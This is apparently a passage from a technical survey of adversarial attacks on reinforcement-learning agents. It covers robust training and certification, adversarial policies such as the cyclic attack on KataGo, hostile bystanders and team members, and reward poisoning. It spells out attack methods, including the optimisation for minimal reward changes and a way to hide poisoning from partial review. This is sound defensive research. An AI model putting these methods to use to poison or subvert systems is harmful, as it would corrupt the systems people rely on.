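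1. Freeze the agent and train an SA-RL attacker to lower its return.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent on episodes with the attacker's false observations.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

PA-ATLA does the same with the PA-AD attacker. Both methods need extra experience and a second network. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that PA-ATLA took almost four times as long as plain PPO on the HalfCheetah running task. A more basic weakness is that the agent only learns to handle the attackers it meets in training, and adversarially trained Go programs have lost to new attackers.

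WocaR-RL avoids training an attacker. It learns a second Q-function that assumes interference at every later step, with the training target

y = r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′),

where A(s′) contains every action that a permitted false observation could induce in state s′. Interval bounds supply this set. In the earlier case of a car that passes at the next step, waiting has an ordinary value of 79.1 but a worst-case value of −91, because a false observation can send the robot into the car. Training on worst-case values therefore gives the robot a much stronger reason to cross before the car arrives. SA-Reg has no such effect, because it treats each state separately.

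In the timing paper, Andam and colleagues propose Advis, a less resource-intensive way to estimate the return under attack from recorded episodes. It gives more weight to episodes that an attack would make more likely and less weight to those it would make less likely. If the worst permitted observations would halve the probability of the recorded action at each of three steps, the episode counts only (1/2)³ = 1/8 as much. Because these factors multiply, a few recordings can dominate the estimate for a long episode. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode and weights that vary less.

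### Why there may be no best policy

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is best from every starting state at once. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that such a policy may not exist when the strongest attacker alters the agent's observations, at least among Markov policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone.

The intersection is a simple example. Suppose the attacker can interfere at only one step and can show the robot either an empty road or a car, whatever is really there. As before, going is worth 100 on a clear road and −100 in front of a car, and waiting is worth 89 in both. If the road is clear, the attacker shows whichever picture makes the robot less likely to go, so the best policy is to go whichever picture the robot sees. If a car is there, the attacker shows whichever picture makes the robot more likely to go, so the best policy is always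 to wait. No policy can do both, but without an attacker there is no conflict, because the robot can tell from the picture which state it is in.

Some policy still has the best average over starting states, but it may be one nobody wants. In this example, if a car is present less than 5.5% of the time, the policy with the best average ignores the camera and always goes.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, use a later model that allows only false observations that don't change the best action. Under this restriction, an optimal robust policy exists and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy. They think the model fits most practical tasks. That may be right for slight sensor errors, but the model excludes by definition the attacker at the intersection, whose false observations do change the best action.

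Memory gives the agent more evidence about the true state. Suppose an attacker can shift the measured distance to a car by up to 5 m. A reading of 20 m then fits any true distance from 15 to 25 m. If the agent knows the car's speed, each earlier reading gives another range for the present distance, and the true distance must lie in all of them. If the errors are random, the overlap soon narrows. But if the attacker adds 5 m to every reading, the range stays as wide as it was after one reading. Memory therefore protects against attacks that contradict earlier observations, but not against false readings that have been consistent from the start. To let agents use earlier observations, Zhang and colleagues gave some of their ATLA agents recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step.

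### Certificates from added noise

An agent that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against an untested one. A certificate is a proven lower bound on the agent's performance under any attack that changes the observations by no more than a stated amount. The usual way to obtain one for a large network is to add random noise to the observations.

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number the agent observes. Over the whole episode, the square root of the sum of the attacker's squared changes cannot exceed a budget B. The attacker may spread this budget evenly or save it for certain moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong.

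Let p be the probability that the noisy agent reaches a chosen return when nobody attacks. The derivation is easiest if noise and attack affect a single number η:

1. Without an attack, η follows a normal distribution with mean 0. The attacker adds B, which moves the mean to B.
2. The agent succeeds for some set of values of η. The defender knows that this set has probability p but not which values it contains, so the bound has to hold for the worst such set.
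3. The worst set contains the values that the attack makes rarest compared with before. The attack multiplies the density at η by exp((2Bη − B²) / 2σ²), which grows with η. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, the worst set therefore consists of all values below some cut-off c.
4. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The set must have probability p without an attack, so Φ(c/σ) = p and c = σΦ⁻¹(p).
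5. Under attack, the probability of landing below c is Φ((c − B)/σ). Inserting c gives

P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The noise has the same spread in every direction, so a fixed series of perturbations with total size B has the same effect as a shift of B in one number. A real attacker can react to the noise and actions so far, and the shifted distribution is then no longer a simple Gaussian. The main contribution of Kumar and colleagues is a proof that the bound still holds against such an attacker. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly, and then that, in the worst case, no reactive attacker can do more harm than one who applies a single perturbation of size B to the first number of the first observation.

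For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. If B/σ = 1, the agent still succeeds with probability at least Φ(1.33), or about 0.91. The guarantee falls to 0.63 for B/σ = 2 and to 0.25 for B/σ = 3. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time without an attack, the guarantee is only 0.61 at B/σ = 1.

The developer has to estimate p from test episodes, which lowers the guarantee a little. With the general inequality that Kumar and colleagues use for graded scores, the margin of error is about 0.014 for 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. Even if the agent succeeds in every episode, the developer can only use p = 0.986, which gives a guarantee of 0.89 at B/σ = 1. Applying the bound to every possible score and adding up the results gives a lower bound on the mean return.

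Kumar and colleagues tested the method on a single round of Pong, 250 steps of Freeway, Cartpole (balancing a pole) and Mountain Car (driving a car up a hill). In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' certified mean score under any attack within the budget was higher than an undefended agent's score under one actual attack. The smoothed agents also scored well above their certified means when attacked, but it is unclear whether this was because the bound was loose or the attack was weak.

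Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, can also certify individual actions. They average the Q-values over noisy copies of an observation and rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action then has value q₁ and the second-best q₂, no perturbation smaller than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can change the action. Values of 0.8 and 0.6 give a radius of 0.29σ, while 0.8 and 0.75 give only 0.08σ. More noise raises σ but also tends to bring the two values together, so developers have to find a balance. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically during play. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a guarantee built on unchanged actions fails for the whole episode as soon as one step lacks it, even if that step hardly matters. CROP offers a partial remedy, a search through the action changes that an attacker could cause, which yields a lower bound on the total reward.

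### Better certificates and their limits

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) certifies the mean return by solving a convex optimisation problem instead of working one threshold at a time. It also handles other budgets, including a limit on how many actions an attacker may change. It reports tighter bounds than policy smoothing for the same kind of observation budget. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy smoothing bound is the best possible without further assumptions about the task, so any improvement probably comes from how the two methods deal with a limited number of test episodes.

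Another approach is to train a policy that is easier to certify. Noise alone lowers the agent's return, and the certified return falls quickly towards zero as the budget grows. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) add a training term that enlarges an estimate of the certified radius at each step. This term can distort the Q-values, so a second network learns them in the ordinary way and the main network imitates its actions. The researchers report certified returns up to twice those of earlier training methods for agents with a limited set of actions.

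A policy with a high mean return can also have rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) therefore certifies lower bounds on the exponential utility (1/β) · log E[exp(βG)], where G is the return and a negative β expresses aversion to risk. Suppose the robot earns 100 in 99% of crossings and −100 in the 1% that end in a collision, for a mean of 98. The utility is 93.8 for β = −0.01 and −8 for β = −0.05, so a 1% chance of collision is unacceptable under the second setting. In standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, even those on the plain mean, and especially for large budgets. Too much risk aversion made the policies overcautious and lowered the bounds again.

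All these guarantees apply only to the noisy agent in the environment where the developer tested it. The smoothing bound does not cover a slippery floor, altered motor commands or a hostile opponent, and replaying a recording would change the observations by more than any practical perturbation budget allows. With a guarantee of 0.91, the other 9% of episodes could involve anything from a harmless delay to a collision.

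The budget is also smaller than it may appear, because it has to cover every frame in a round. The attack that took a DQN from the best score in Pong to the worst changed each pixel by at most one brightness step. A round lasts about 100 steps, and each new frame has 84 × 84 pixels, so the total size of such an attack can reach √(84 × 84 × 100) = 840 brightness steps. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of 840, but brightness only runs from 0 to 255. Policy smoothing therefore cannot usefully certify a Pong agent against that attack. Kumar and colleagues also found that their certificates do not scale to a full game. The bound must hold even for a task in which one disturbed observation decides the whole outcome, so it does not account for the fact that losing a point in Pong leaves the rest of the game unaffected.

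### What robustness costs

Li and colleagues (2025) used four simulated bodies to compare ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker. Each "worst" score is the lowest average return under six attacks, from random noise to SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Task | Budget per reading | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: worst | Robust training: no attack | Robust training: worst |
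|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training reduced the ordinary return by between 32% and 72%. The robust HalfCheetah has a higher average return than the ordinary one only if the worst attack occurs in more than about 74% of episodes, and the robust Ant only if it occurs in more than about 44%. Unless attacks are that common, the case for robust training has to rest on harm that the return does not measure, such as a broken robot or an injured person.

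Li and colleagues attribute the weak performance of robustly trained policies to the training process rather than the task. They argue that a very strong attacker creates many local optima where training gets stuck, leaving policies that are hard to fool but achieve little. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training, and they report that it consistently improves on plain robust training. They also measure robustness as the fraction of return lost under attack, which can be misleading on its own because a robot that never moves would get a perfect score.

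### Comparing defences under the same attacks

A score under attack is meaningful only for the set of attackers used in the test. In the Advis paper, Andam and colleagues trained six defences with PPO for 2 million steps each and tested every agent against the same 2,328 learned attackers, with the same budgets as in the table above. Each cell shows the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any attack.

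| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis has the best worst-case return on all three tasks, though it loses a good deal of ordinary return on Hopper and Walker2d. Its developers ran the comparison with their own versions of the other methods and left out the SA-Reg penalty that earlier work had combined with them. The WocaR-RL result is therefore weak evidence about the method as originally published. The Walker2d scores also vary by more than 1,000 points for most defences. Still, the SA-Reg result on HalfCheetah supports Li and colleagues'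 explanation of why robustness reduces ordinary return, since it shows that a policy can be both fast and hard to fool at this budget.

Testing with a single attack can give a misleading ranking of defences. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA kept a return of 4,701 under the SA-RL attackers, more than twice the 2,155 that Advis kept. But robust Sarsa, which attacks using a separately trained Q-network, reduced PA-ATLA to 1,624 and Advis only to 3,190. SA-RL can in theory find the strongest attack, but its training may fail to do so in practice. In the paper by Li and colleagues, a robustly trained hopper scored 3,156 under the critic-based attack and 2,101 without any attack, so a test limited to that attack would have found no weakness.

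Test results also depend on the attacker's training settings. Andam and colleagues tried 432 settings of PA-AD on six defences and found that the strongest 5% for one defence were mostly different from the strongest 5% for another. A tester who reuses settings that worked on an older defence will probably overrate a new one. They also warn against averaging results over attackers, because an agent with a good average can still fail completely against a few. Thorough testing takes a lot of computation, about 8,300 processor-hours per task for the six defences.

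Some defences filter a policy's observations without changing the policy. Mohan and colleagues tested seven such filters in the RoAd-RL benchmark, including rounding, added noise, clipping of outliers and a moving average over the last three observations. The benchmark covers DQN, PPO and SAC (another policy-based method) on lunar landing and highway driving, with 192 combinations of attack and defence. Some common filters did more damage than the attacks, while the moving average consistently did well. Rounding can do harm by introducing larger errors than the attack does. If a reading runs from −1 to 1, storing it in 4 bits leaves steps of about 0.13 and errors of up to 0.07, whereas the largest perturbation in the RoAd-RL library's usage example is 0.05.

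The good result for the moving average needs a stronger test, because RoAd-RL's attacks use the gradients of the policy alone and don't account for the filter applied after the attack. Perturbations that change direction from frame to frame partly cancel out in the average. An adaptive attack, designed against the defence in place, could push in the same direction for three frames in a row, and the average would then pass the perturbation on at full strength.

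## Exploiting a policy through the behaviour of other agents

A hostile driver usually cannot edit the images from a robot's camera, but they can choose where to drive, and the camera will record the result accurately. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an adversary could defeat a learned agent just by acting in the same environment. They compared this to automated trading, where an attacker can place orders that appear in the victim's market data but cannot alter anyone else's orders.

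### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked existing policies for games between two simulated robots. Each agent observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps by self-play, which here means practising against old versions of their opponent.

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. As in the SA-RL attack on observations, the victim's policy π stays fixed and becomes part of the adversary's environment, which gives

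T_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where a is the adversary's action and the sum is over the victim's possible actions b. Here the adversary only moves its own body instead of falsifying sensor readings. It needs to see what the victim does but needs no access to the network. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen victim realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it.

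Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper didn't stand up either. In sumo wrestling, where a fall loses the game, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

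Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims fail against any unfamiliar opponent by having them play opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the blocking game, so unfamiliarity explains very little of the result there. They won up to 30–50% of penalty shoot-outs, where unfamiliarity may explain part of the result.

A second test fixed the runner's reading of the blocker's position at the blocker's usual starting place. This raised an ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary the runner won 99% of games. The runner had evidently been falling because of its own reaction to what it observed, not because the adversary physically obstructed it.

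Gleave and colleagues also suspected that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of their input numbers, as with images. The adversary did much worse in sumo between four-legged "ants", where its position makes up 15 of the victim's inputs, than between humanoids, where it makes up 24. This is weak evidence, because a four-legged body is also harder to topple.

The obvious defence, training the runner further against the adversary, cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against an ordinary blocker. Training against both kinds of opponent reduced the forgetting, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues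 see this as some progress, because the new adversaries had to interfere physically with the runner instead of confusing it.

### The attack on KataGo

The simulated wrestlers were not especially good at their games, so better agents might not have had such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

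KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network has a policy head, which gives probabilities for the next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and uses the network to choose which branches to explore. The number of visits measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players.

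They adapted KataGo's own training procedure in three ways:

1. In victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, since it should exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
2. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent thinks like the program doing the searching. In adversarial tree search, a copy of the victim's network supplies the victim's moves in the tree.
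3. The adversary starts with random weights, so it would lose every game against the full program. It first meets early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that search more and more.

Adversarial search requires grey-box access, which anyone who can run a copy of the program has. The faster version takes KataGo's moves directly from its policy head, as if KataGo did not search. An exact version would repeat KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree. If the adversary uses 600 visits, about half of them at KataGo's turns, and KataGo uses 4,096, choosing a single move would take over a million network evaluations. Wang and colleagues mostly used the faster version.

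The first adversary took 20.4 days to train on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, as if the game were already won, and the adversary passed too. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained and configured to use, an area doesn't count if it still contains enemy stones, so the adversary had more points. Human players would normally agree to remove the stray stones, so this trick mainly exploits a scoring convention. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

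A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a weakness in KataGo's actual play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it first, as even an amateur would. But for most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

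| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. When KataGo searched ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 84%. At that setting, a single KataGo move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary searched only 600 visits per move, and searching more did not help it.

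To find where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ only by the stone that closes the ring. The network's internal signals were similar up to layer 25 and then diverged strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same channels, which suggests they are involved in the weakness.

### Beating a champion and losing to amateurs

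The adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The loss to amateurs shows that the adversary does not beat KataGo by being a better Go program overall. Wang and colleagues would hesitate to call a win by a better program an attack.

Non-transitivity also helps explain why self-play can leave such gaps. An agent that learns rock-paper-scissors by beating the latest version of itself can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy, but practical training is not guaranteed to. The attack on KataGo is a counterexample to some researchers' earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger.

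The worst-case weakness of a policy π is called its exploitability,

E(π) = max over α of U(α, π) − v.

Here U(α, π) is the expected payoff of an opponent α against π, and v is the opponent's expected payoff if both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and both players get each colour equally often, v is 0. Winning 97.3% of games gives an average payoff of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. Any trained adversary gives only a lower bound, because a better one may exist. Nobody can compute the exact value for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions.

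The trained adversary transferred poorly to two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these few wins are surprising, because the adversary loses to amateurs and its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo.

Humans could use the strategy far more effectively. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players have used the cyclic attack against several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in a public program and use it against a private one.

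### Three defences for KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. They wanted a program that doesn't make blunders a human would easily avoid and that takes a lot of computation to defeat. They measured the second property by the computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without using more computation per move than the victim. For a share of 50%, the computation used to train the victim is an upper limit, because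 a copy of the victim would win half the games. The attack's training computation as a fraction of the victim's is therefore a natural measure.

| Defence | New adversary | Attack compute (share of victim's) | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
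| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary from the rounds | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 5% | 81% at 512 visits; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

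The compute figures come from the full version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) and include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The paper puts the original attack at 10% of KataGo's training compute instead of 14% because it uses a higher estimate of that compute.

KataGo's December 2023 network had trained on cyclic positions for a year, but a new cyclic adversary still beat it. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo then needed to recapture one stone, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the move, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survived.

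In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the cyclic and gift attacks to the training data. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues trained an older cyclic adversary for another 293 GPU-days, after which it won 56% of games against the May network at 65,536 visits. This additional training used about 0.7% as much compute as KataGo's training. The adversary was still improving when they stopped. They did not test the larger KataGo networks, which were also first released in May.

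The second defence repeats rounds of training until, ideally, no attacks remain. In each round, the victim plays 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trains against the frozen victim. After nine rounds, the victim lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, but 42% of games to the ninth and last adversary at 65,536 visits.

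Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It found another variant of that attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096, where its progress stalled. A second separately trained adversary also failed at high visit counts. The original adversary had quickly learned to win at high visit counts against the undefended network, so the nine rounds made KataGo harder to attack.

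However, the hardened network was weaker than the 2022 network from which its training had begun, losing 66% of games between them when both sides used 4,096 visits. The attack half of the procedure also used 18 times as much computation as the defence half, so running many more rounds would take a lot of computation without a faster way to find attacks.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Its developer suggested that such a network may learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch that, at 32,768 visits, played at roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

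The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. The experiment is weak evidence of how much computation an attack needs, because the victim took little computation to train. Including its earlier training, the adversary used more than four times as much as the victim. Tseng and colleagues also cite parallel work in which a hybrid of the two architectures handled a set of cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional network but still made mistakes.

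Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is a source of the weakness, because it pits the program against a single opponent with the same blind spots. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or continuing to update the victim while an attacker is learning. Every adversary described here practised against a frozen copy of its victim, so continued updates would remove a condition that the attacks rely on. However, updating a policy while it is in use could allow an attacker to poison its training.

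It is unclear how far these results apply outside Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In other respects, a Go program should be easier to defend than a driving policy, because the adversary can only place a stone or pass and the rules never change. The clearest lesson is about testing, since KataGo's defenders could stop any particular adversary fairly easily, but success against that adversary was a poor guide to how the program would do against the next one.

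### Bystanders

An adversary on a road does not have to be the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make a victim fail at a task in which the agents had no part. They did this in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a simple driving simulator.

A bystander does not know the victim's reward and often cannot see the whole scene. Peng and colleagues therefore reward it for results that tend to lead to failure, such as damage to the victim or delay. A recurrent network M estimates this reward at each step from the bystander's own observations oₜ. Training makes the estimates add up to a score R, which is known only once the episode is over, by minimising

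(R − Σ M(oₜ))².

| Task | Victims' success without attack | With hostile bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

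The driving results involve three hostile cars and two others, so most of the traffic around the victim was working against it. Three cars could also box in a careful human driver, so the success rates alone do not show whether the victim failed because it was obstructed or because its learned policy had a weakness. A masking test like the one Gleave and colleagues used with the runner would help distinguish the two.

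Retraining the victims against the bystanders raised the victims' success rate under attack from 0% to 80% on one StarCraft map, but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. CAMP, the training method for certifiable policies described earlier, hardly helped in the one-soldier task, where the victim won 6% of games under attack. This is unsurprising, since CAMP protects against altered observations. PATROL, a defence designed for two-player games, raised the victim's win rate under attack to 82%, but the rate fell to 38% when Peng and colleagues changed the number of adversaries and retrained the adversaries.

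### Compromised members of a team

Robots that work as a team rely on one another's behaviour, so a hostile member has more influence on them than an outsider. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) control one team member and use it to steer the others. A separate reinforcement-learning agent works out which action by each victim would hurt the team most. The hostile member then learns to lead the victims towards those actions, without needing access to their networks. Li and colleagues tested the attack in StarCraft II and on simulated bodies with several controllers, and report the first successful attack of this kind on real robot swarms.

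Peng and colleagues object that the team may fail simply because it has lost a useful member. In their own experiments, just one member acting at random severely raised the failure rate. A fair test of influence would therefore compare the hostile member with a random or absent one. They also object that an attacker must first infiltrate the team or hack one of its robots. This is a real obstacle, though probably a smaller one for a large fleet with machines from several suppliers.

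Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who does not control any member but can slightly alter what some of them observe. Their victims are teams trained to earn a high reward while keeping a separate safety cost, which counts violations of safety rules, below a limit. When a compromised agent behaves dangerously, its teammates may compensate, for instance by making room for it. The attack plans for this by choosing the compromised agents' actions a as

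argmax over a of min over ν of Q(s, a, b + ν),

where Q predicts the safety cost, b stands for the teammates' normal actions and ν for their possible corrections, within a limit. The attack then searches for small changes to the compromised agents' observations that make their policies choose these actions. It requires white-box access to the policies and to the critic that estimates Q.

The table shows average results for a simulated robot hand controlled by six agents, three of them compromised, with a budget of 0.06 per reading. Each cell gives the reward, followed by the safety cost. The rows are four training algorithms for safe teams.

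| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66 | 497 / 129 | 538 / 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0 | 597 / 0 | 627 / 21 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7 | 610 / 8 | 635 / 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 27 | 502 / 47 | 552 / 47 |

The planned attack raised the safety cost for all four algorithms, but random noise raised it about as much for MACPO and HASAC-Lag. The two differed more clearly in their effect on reward, which fell under random noise and rose slightly under the planned attack. An operator who watched only the team's task performance might notice the noise but would have no reason to suspect the planned attack. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that operators also compare the critic's predicted safety cost with the observed cost.

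## Corrupting rewards and experience during learning

An attacker who can reach the training process can alter rewards or recorded experience until the behaviour they want looks optimal. An ordinary learner will then adopt that behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the finished policy. The agent behaves this way all the time, unlike a backdoored agent, which does so only when a trigger is present. Some attackers don't need to break in. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that recommendation systems often use clicks and purchases as rewards, which any user can supply.

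### The smallest change that works

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1.0 and action B gives 0.6. The attacker wants B's reward to exceed A's by 0.1, a margin that rules out ties. The attacker must therefore change the difference between the rewards by 0.5, either by changing only A's reward or by splitting the change between A and B.

| Attack | A pays | B pays | Sum of changes | Euclidean size |
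|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower A only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Split the change | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.5 | √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35 |

A real dataset holds many records of each action, and a tabular learner averages their rewards. With 100 records of action A, lowering the reward in every record by 0.5 has the same effect as lowering the reward in one record by 50.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, solved the general problem for a learner that estimates rewards and transitions from a fixed dataset and then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker knows the data and the algorithm, and changes only the rewards, from r to r′. If π†(s) is the action the attacker wants in state s, the task is to minimise the size of r′ − r subject to

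Q(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′)) for every state and action, and

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a.

Here R′ is the average of the altered rewards and ε is the margin. The first line is the Bellman equation with the action the attacker wants in place of the best action. This substitution is valid because the second line makes the two actions the same. Both conditions are linear, so a standard convex solver finds the smallest change to the rewards that satisfies them.

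A solution always exists, because the attacker can choose a Q-table with ε for every target action and 0 for the rest, then calculate the rewards that produce it, which are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the others. An attacker who can change rewards without limit can therefore teach this learner any policy.

### When actions lead to different states

Suppose A now leads to state X, whose only action gives a reward of 0.5, and B leads to state Y, whose only action gives no reward. Either action ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 1.0 + 0.45 = 1.45 and B is still worth 0.6, so the attacker has to change the gap by 0.95 instead of 0.5.

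But the attacker can now change four rewards. The attack with the smallest Euclidean size, 0.50, moves the rewards for A and B by 0.26 each and those in X and Y by 0.24 each. Changing only A and B would require an attack of size 0.67. The attacker could also reverse the choice by changing only the rewards in X and Y, with an attack of size 0.75. A reviewer who checked only the rewards for A and B would then find nothing wrong.

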